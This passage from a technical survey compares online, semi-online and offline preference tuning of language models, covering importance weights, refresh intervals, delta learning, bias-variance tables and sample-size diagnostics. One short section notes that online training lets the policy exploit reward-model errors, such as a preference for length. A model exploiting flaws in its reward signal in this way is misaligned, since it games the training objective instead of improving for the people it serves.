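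HyPO does not change the implicit weights of the offline pairs, so its results suggest that part of the benefit of online sampling comes from controlling what the policy does outside the data. This control does not account for the whole benefit, since HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's.

### Online and offline training from the same preferences

New responses also need new labels, which for open-ended tasks usually come from a reward model. That model was trained on older responses, so as the policy changes, the mismatch between old responses and the current policy reappears in the reward model's training data.

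*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether online training still helps when all its labels come from a model trained on the offline data. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for the human judge and relabeled four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabeled pairs. The online method first trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label samples from the current policy. Both methods used the IPO loss and policies of the same size.

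Online training won more comparisons than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks. The researchers tried several settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so tuning does not explain the advantage. But the small preference model agreed less and less with the large one as the policy moved away from the original data. With both methods, win rates eventually fell as training continued.

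#### The same pairs in a different order

To test whether the online method did better only because it saw better data, Tang, Guo and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. Training on them in the original order would reproduce the online run. Shuffling them removed most of the advantage on three of the four tasks, but not on the dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Slight shuffling did no harm.

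The implicit weights are one possible explanation. Every response was on-policy when it was sampled, but after shuffling it is off-policy when the new policy trains on it. The new policy trains on responses from the end of the online run when it would rarely generate them itself, and it may train on early responses after it has become unlikely to generate them.

However, the result depended on the loss. When the researchers trained only on the winning response of each pair, as in supervised fine-tuning, the shuffled data worked about as well as online sampling. This suggests that stale samples were harmful mainly when combined with the contrastive loss, which also lowers the probability of the losing response.

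Offline training on pairs from the final online policy improved the starting model only slightly, even though that policy wrote much better responses. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. In this setting, closeness to the policy being trained mattered more than response quality, but the models were small by current standards. With larger policies, training on shuffled data came closer to matching online sampling on two of the three tasks tested.

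### How often must the samples be refreshed?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that generates the samples receives the latest parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in separate runs on mathematics problems, scored by an automatic checker, and on requests from real users, scored by a reward model. For the mathematics runs, the table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500. For the user-request runs, it gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates and Arena-Hard scores, both judged by GPT-4o.

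| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, offline DPO achieved a little over half of the gain from online DPO, and refreshing every 100 updates achieved all of it. On user requests, offline DPO achieved only a quarter of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Refreshing every 10 updates recovered nearly all of that gain but only about two-thirds of the gain on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues found refreshing every 100 updates too unstable for user requests.

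The offline responses came from the starting model, so every implicit weight was 1 at the first update, and the gap between offline and online training is not due to third-party data. The staleness of the responses may not explain the whole gap, because in some runs the researchers also updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the generator, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, a similar change accounted for most of the improvement.

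A refresh interval that works in one setup may fail in another, because the same number of updates can move the policy by different amounts. In Tajwar and colleagues' Min Length scenario, samples at most three updates old already slowed PPO down. The change in a response's log-probability since sampling is a more direct measure because it determines the effective weight. This change depends on the learning rate and the length of the response as well as the number of updates.

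**Reusing samples** is different from delaying their use. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO learned about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, probably because of its clipping. A supervised method that imitated the best of several samples improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more.

#### What online training can damage

Frequently refreshing the samples also lets the policy exploit errors in the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives 1% of responses an undeserved top score. If training always uses the highest-scoring of eight samples as the chosen response, about 8% of prompts will have at least one such response among their samples. Training then makes these responses more common in the next round.

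In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model favored long responses, and the policy's responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training. They chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this effect. Online training on user requests alone also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both user requests and math problems avoided this loss, with 57.3% accuracy on MATH-500 and a 65.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

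Online training can also make its own training data less varied. In the mathematics runs, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply with both DPO and GRPO. The policy became more certain of each token, so its samples varied less, which makes unusual correct solutions harder to find. Adding an entropy term to the objective did not reliably prevent the fall in entropy. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but its samples came from the unchanged starting model, so this measurement could not have detected one.

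### Strong results from fully off-policy pairs

Preference tuning can work well even when the model being trained wrote none of the responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it already produces. A first test used only UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than the ones being trained. The table shows the scores, averaged over eight benchmarks.

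| Model | Before training | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the weaker models did harm, but preferring their better responses to their worse ones helped slightly.

The gains were larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 before preference tuning to 63.4 after tuning on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote the chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected one. Tuning on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. The Qwen pairs needed no judge because the larger model's response was always labeled as chosen, and GPT-4o agreed with these labels 80.5% of the time.

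#### Why a difference can be enough

DPO can push a model far beyond its training examples. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three sections and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word made a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. In both DPO runs, the model learned the direction of the preference and continued past the chosen responses.

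Song and colleagues describe similar extrapolation in a model with three responses that start out equally likely. Their feature vectors are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a response's logit is a weighted sum of its features. If the data contain a preference for the second response over the third, DPO increases the weight on the first feature and reduces the weight on the second. Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0) raises the probability of the first response, which is not in the data, from 33% to 67%. The probability of the chosen response falls to 24% and that of the rejected one to 9%. This likelihood displacement is useful if the first response is the best of the three.

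*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also analyzes a student model that learns from two teachers in logistic regression. Let α be the cosine similarity between a model's parameters and the correct ones, so that a perfect model has α = 1. The student improves with high probability if

(α_chosen − α_rejected) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

together with conditions on the number of features and the training time. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors matches the student's own errors. If the student has α = 0.8 and the teachers have 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, and the overlap must be below 0.09. With many features, it is usually close to zero because the errors point in unrelated directions. A student can therefore learn from two teachers that are both worse than itself, provided it stops before it absorbs too many of their errors.

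A similar cancellation could limit the harm from extreme implicit weights. Two Qwen models probably share many patterns that Tülu lacks. These patterns make both responses in a pair unlikely under Tülu, but because both responses contain them, their contributions to the DPO gradient partly cancel. The paper did not test this explanation.

#### Where delta learning stops working

Across 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, performance rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Tülu got worse in two pairings, where it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. Both chosen and rejected responses became less likely during these runs. The researchers suggest that training was making good behavior less likely, since even the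 rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own.

Published recipes for open models have adopted the method. *Olmo 3* reports that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B made its reasoning model worse, but that pairing the same traces with much worse responses for DPO gave a useful training signal.

The gains do not always carry over to other models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on pairs from different sources and measured the change in its average score on seven benchmarks. The average was 40.2% before training.

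| Source of the pairs | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | +0.15 points |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | +0.17 points |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | +1.32 points |
| Preference mix for OLMo 2 1B | +3.18 points |

All four datasets are off-policy for this model, so that alone does not explain why three of them helped so much less. Relying on a single pair of generators may be part of the reason. A large gap in model size was not enough. The preference mix's advantage was also uneven. It gained 9.2 points on an instruction-following test and none on MATH-500.

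These studies show that off-policy pairs can be very useful, but not that they match online training. The Tülu comparison, for example, was between two fixed datasets.

### Does mixing in outside responses help?

The policy's own samples show its current behavior, and outside responses can add ones it rarely generates. Combining the two worked best in Zhou and colleagues' WPO experiments, but pairs sampled entirely from the policy worked best in *3D-Properties*.

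Pairing a model's own response with another model's has also had uneven results. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own responses lowered the score to 62.7 and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. In *3D-Properties*, however, a similar combination with rejected responses from a different model family made the smaller model worse.

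One way to decide which outside responses the policy should imitate is to compare them with its own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes doing this for a chosen share of the prompts. The model generates eight responses, a reward model selects the best, and that response forms a new pair with the dataset's original chosen response. The dataset's response can then stay preferred where it is better and become the rejected one where the model's is better. The procedure depends on the reward model comparing responses from different sources without favoring one style.

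The order of training may matter too. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* notes that researchers seldom train with on-policy data before off-policy data, perhaps because the run then ends on the mismatched data that on-policy sampling was meant to avoid. Starting with off-policy data has a clearer rationale, because it can make useful responses likely enough for the policy to generate, and on-policy training can then refine them.

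## How do the two remedies trade bias against variance?

Truncation leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Sampling from the current policy leaves only random error, but every new response needs a new label. Mean squared error puts both on one scale. For an average over n independent responses it is

bias² + variance/n

where the variance is that of a single weighted response.

### Estimating the policy's average reward

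In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have policy probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and data frequencies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If their rewards are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, the policy's true average reward is 0.45 + 0.063 + 0.01 = 0.523. The table shows how well four methods estimate it.

| Method | Bias | Variance per response | Error, n = 1 | Error, n = 7 | Error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
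| On-policy sampling | 0 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.0008 | 0.00006 |
| Exact weights | 0 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.107 | 0.0075 |
| Weights truncated at 2 | −0.25 | 0.139 | 0.201 | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| No correction | +0.287 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

Truncation cuts A's weight from 4.5 to 2, which removes 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from the estimate. Among the three methods that use existing data, leaving the data uncorrected works best with up to 4 responses, truncating the weights with 5 to 9, and using exact weights with 10 or more. An estimate from a single on-policy response has a lower error than a truncated estimate from any number of existing responses.

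#### Subtracting the average first

Most of the variance of exact weights comes from changes in the sum of the weights, as with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Subtracting a constant from the rewards before weighting and adding it back afterwards removes most of this variance. If the constant is the true mean, 0.523, the rewards become −0.023, 0.177 and 0.477.

| Method | Bias | Variance per response |
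|---|---|---|
| On-policy sampling | 0 | 0.0056 |
| Exact weights | 0 | 0.0030 |
| Weights truncated at 2 | +0.0115 | 0.0012 |
| No correction | +0.287 | 0.041 |

Exact weights now beat on-policy sampling because A's large weight multiplies a number close to zero, and because the data contain many more of the rare responses B and C, which account for 91% of the on-policy variance. Truncation does better than exact weights when there are fewer than 14 responses, and the two tie at 14.

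Nobody knows the true mean in advance, but dividing by the sum of the weights has nearly the same effect. For large samples, Owen gives the variance of this normalized estimate as the average of w²(r − mean)², which is again 0.0030. The best sampling distribution for it is proportional to π × |r − mean|. Here, that distribution would draw A, B and C 50%, 38% and 12% of the time and reduce the variance to 0.0017.

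Exact weights have an advantage over on-policy sampling only when rewards are precise. If the labels contain random noise, exact weights multiply its variance by the average squared weight, which is 4.08, and the advantage disappears once the noise has a standard deviation above about 0.03. At 0.46, like that of the yes-or-no labels discussed earlier, exact weights have four times the variance of on-policy sampling. Even a good outcome model cannot remove this noise.

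### From a value to a gradient

Each response contributes (reward − baseline) × ∇log π(y) to the gradient used in training. This contribution is a vector, so its variance is its average squared distance from the mean vector. The next table uses one logit per response and a baseline of 0.523. The true gradient has a length of 0.027.

| Method | Length of the bias | Variance per response |
|---|---|---|
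| On-policy sampling | 0 | 0.0080 |
| Exact weights | 0 | 0.00080 |
| Weights truncated at 2 | 0.0016 | 0.00085 |
| No correction | 0.33 | 0.095 |

Exact weights are ten times as precise as on-policy sampling here. Response A has the only large weight, but its gradient has a length of just 0.13. Its contribution points in roughly the same direction as the average, so truncating its weight adds bias and slightly increases the variance. Truncation is therefore less accurate than exact weights at every sample size.

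Label noise does not reverse this result, because A's small gradient shrinks the noise too. The choice of baseline does change the size of the gap. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, derive the baseline that minimizes the variance of a weighted gradient:

b = Σ w²‖∇log π‖² r / Σ w²‖∇log π‖²

In the example, the best baseline is 0.58 with exact weights and 0.71 with on-policy samples. With these baselines, the variances are 0.0005 and 0.0015 respectively, so they differ by a factor of about three instead of ten.

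Off-policy samples can be better than on-policy ones, and this result is general. In *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling*, Papini, Manganini and colleagues (2024) prove that the sampling distribution with the lowest gradient variance is proportional to the policy's probability times the length of the gradient contribution. For the three responses, that distribution would be 9% A, 69% B and 22% C. Usually no policy can produce the ideal distribution exactly, so they train a second policy to approximate it. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) also considers the gradient's direction and favors actions whose gradients align with the expected gradient.

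Both papers choose where the samples come from. The responses in a preference dataset are already fixed, but one can add on-policy responses to them. If half come from the policy and half from the dataset, the mixture weight mentioned earlier, π/(½μ + ½π), is the exact weight and adds no bias. For the average reward, with the true mean subtracted, this mixture has a variance of 0.0022, lower than either source alone.

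Without correction, the average update is 13 times as long as the on-policy gradient and points about 42 degrees away from it. The update mainly raises C, while the on-policy gradient mainly raises B. Since C has the highest reward, this error could speed up learning. Mean squared error measures how well a method estimates the on-policy gradient, not how good the final policy will be.

#### Long responses

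The three-response example favors exact weights even more in DPO, because the pair with the largest weight (4.5², or about 20) consists of two copies of A and has zero gradient. Real policies rarely repeat a long response word for word, so even their typical responses have sizable gradients, and large weights fall on responses that affect the update.

In the earlier two-token example, 1,000-token responses had an average squared weight of 21,000. A cap of 10 would reduce that to less than 2 but remove about 70% of the total weight. For a quantity unrelated to the weights, truncation would have the lower mean squared error in samples of up to about 43,000 responses, compared with 10 to 14 responses in the short example. Dividing by the sum of the capped weights would restore the scale of the estimate but not the balance between responses.

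### A bound on clipping bias

When no one can compute the bias of truncation, a bound may help. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, consider a single token whose weight π/μ a method clips to the range from 1 − c to 1 + c. They prove that, for a given context, the bias of the gradient is at most

A_max × G × Σ max(|π(y) − μ(y)| − c μ(y), 0)

where A_max is the largest possible advantage and G is the largest possible length of ∇log π. The full bound averages this over contexts. It never increases as c grows, and it reaches zero once c is at least as large as the greatest deviation of any weight from 1.

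Weights cannot be negative, so c = 1 is the same as truncation at 2. In the example, the sum is then 0.5 and the bound is 0.32, about 200 times the actual bias of 0.0016. The bound is much larger because it must hold even if the response that loses weight has the largest advantage and the largest gradient. In the example, that response is A, which has the smallest of both.

Wu and Xu also measured the bias that arises when the same model generates text with one program and computes gradients with another. Rounding differences then make μ differ slightly from π. They examined the first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 500 questions.

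| Number format during generation | Bias without correction | Bias with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 3.1% to 3.4% of the gradient | 0.05% to 0.15% |
| 8-bit weights | 11.4% | 5.5% |

These figures exclude one 16-bit setup with much larger rounding errors. Without correction, the bound was 9 to 11 times the measured bias.

The mismatch is far larger with third-party data. Neither the bound nor the token ratio accounts for how often the policy would have reached each context. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) applies a random acceptance test to each token to limit the bias of token ratios. Tokens that pass get a weight of 1, and the others keep their ratio.

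### When mild bias may be acceptable

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* argues for accepting the full bias. Its method trains a model's first attempts on the second answers it gives after reading a critique. The exact weight is the probability of the second answer without the critique divided by its probability with the critique.

On AIME competition problems, the average log-ratio between the two policies was only 0.13 per token but 142 per response, a ratio of more than 10⁶¹, which made whole-response weights useless. On logic puzzles and mathematics, two kinds of clipped token weights made training unstable, and dropping the weights gave higher accuracy. The paper concludes that variance did more harm than bias, and that mild bias is benign by comparison.

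However, a mismatch of 142 nats per response is large. A better explanation for the result may be that the bias helps by pushing the model toward the second answers, which are usually better than the first. The argument is therefore strongest for distillation from a better source. It gives less support for leaving rejected responses uncorrected, because an excess push away from those is not directed toward better answers.

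Dropping the weights also makes the baseline part of the objective. With exact weights, a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged, but without weights the baseline changes that average. The paper used the average reward of the first attempts as its baseline. Using the average reward of the second attempts instead would have made the update zero whenever all the second attempts were correct, even if the first attempts were still failing.

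### Counting the cost of labels

The comparisons so far give every method the same number of responses, although a new response with a new label costs more than one already in the dataset. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* supports an older principle, due to Hammersley and Handscomb, that the efficiency of a simulation is inversely proportional to its variance times the labor it takes. For two unbiased methods with the same budget, on-policy sampling therefore wins if

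variance with exact weights / on-policy variance > cost of a new response / cost of an existing one

Suppose that training on a response costs 1 unit, generating it costs 3, a reward model's label costs 1 and a human label costs 1,000. The cost ratio is then 5 with a reward model and 1,004 with human labels. In the first table the variance ratio is 135, so on-policy sampling is better with the reward model and exact weights are better with human labels. In the other two tables the variance ratio is below 1, so exact weights are better at any cost ratio above 1. For 1,000-token responses the variance ratio could be around 21,000, which would make on-policy sampling better even with human labels.

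The rule assumes an unlimited supply of existing data at a constant price, and it does not apply to biased methods such as truncation, whose error can never fall below its squared bias. With the mean subtracted, that minimum is 0.00013, and 43 on-policy responses would give a lower error than any amount of existing data with truncated weights. This could justify buying even expensive labels for a small on-policy sample.

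Reward models have their own biases. If a reward model scored the policy's responses 0.02 too high on average, the squared bias would be 0.0004, three times the minimum for truncation. Given enough data, truncated weights with accurate human labels would then be more accurate than on-policy sampling with the reward model. The lower cost of the reward model's labels is therefore a reason to prefer on-policy sampling only if those labels are also accurate.

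### Diagnostics and their limits

Huang and colleagues found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted failures in reinforcement learning on old samples. In a run with samples up to 10 updates old, it fell before accuracy did, even though they had truncated the weights at 8. They therefore multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its on-policy value, so a fall to a quarter of that value halves the learning rate. With this rule and the baseline described above, a model trained on slightly old samples matched the accuracy of fully on-policy training on a mathematics task in 42 hours instead of 105.

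The formula assumes that weights and gradients are nearly unrelated. For the three responses, it implies that each response from the data is worth about 0.25 on-policy responses. The true figure is 0.007 for the raw average reward, 1.8 after subtracting the mean, and 10 for the gradient in the table. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that the same weighted sample can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a version of the formula that multiplies each weight by the size of its reward. This helps, but the result still cannot exceed the number of samples, so it never shows that off-policy data are better than on-policy data.

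Effective sample size also does not measure bias. Truncating the weights at 2 raises the value in the example from 0.25 to 0.30, and removing the weights altogether raises it to 1, the maximum.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all weights, averaging this ratio over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. Even when all weights are equal, a batch of 128 has a ratio of 0.008, which is close to that threshold, so the check is more informative on a larger sample.

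They also give a case in which it fails. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a million responses, while the target gives one of them half of its probability and spreads the rest evenly. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss that response. All the observed weights are about 0.5 and the largest share is 0.001, although half of the target is missing. The average weight would reveal the problem here, because it is about 0.5 instead of 1.

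The estimated variance is even less trustworthy. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a test that stops sampling when the estimated variance is small will probably stop by a sample size that does not depend on how different the two distributions are. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) uses the largest observed ratios to check how heavy the tail is. When the true variance is infinite, plain weighted estimates can still jump after 100,000 draws.

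Log-probability histograms are the most practical check when μ is unknown, because they require only the policy. They compare the policy's log-probabilities for the responses in the data with those for its own responses to the same prompts. If the two histograms overlap little, most of the data are responses the policy rarely generates. Overlap does not prove that the policy often generates responses like those in the data, because very different responses can have similar probabilities. Averaging per token makes responses of different lengths comparable but hides how differences accumulate over a response. In the text-feedback experiment, the difference was 0.13 per token but 142 per response.

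### Choosing by case

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| μ known, responses of a few tokens | exact weights, normalized, with a baseline |
| μ known, long responses from a recent copy of the policy | token or prefix ratios with limits, and frequent refreshes |
| μ unknown or very different, long responses, cheap and accurate labels | sampling from the current policy |
| μ unknown or very different, long responses, costly labels | plain off-policy pairs with a limit on the push against rejected responses, plus a small labeled sample from the policy |

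Knowing μ helps little when long responses come from a very different model, because even the exact weights are unusable. When labels are costly, the small on-policy sample serves first as a test. If its labels show that the policy has become worse, training can stop before the damage grows. Regardless of label cost, off-policy pairs also remain useful when they contain good responses that the policy would almost never generate.

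#### Rare failures that training must still penalize

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 responses. On-policy training data would rarely include this failure, and a sample of 10,000 responses would include none 37% of the time. Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% would take a million samples by Owen's rule. If half of an off-policy dataset consisted of such failures, each with an exact weight of 0.0002, about 100 responses would be enough for the same precision.

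Samples for this purpose need to be chosen carefully. In Owen's software project example, lengthening every task left a tiny effective sample size, but lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date cut the variance by a factor of about 1,200 compared with direct simulation. For a language model, the equivalent would be to collect prompts and responses close to the failure instead of generally unusual text.

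Exact weights are appropriate for measuring such a failure, but they may penalize it too weakly, because an example with a weight of 0.0002 would hardly affect training. If one dangerous answer does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary mistakes, the reward should reflect that, and the product of weight and penalty is then large enough to affect training. DPO has no explicit reward, but a larger multiplier on these pairs can serve the same purpose.

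The extra push needs a stopping point, such as a gate or a fixed margin. The chosen response should also differ clearly from the rejected one, so that likelihood displacement does not move the probability to another harmful answer.
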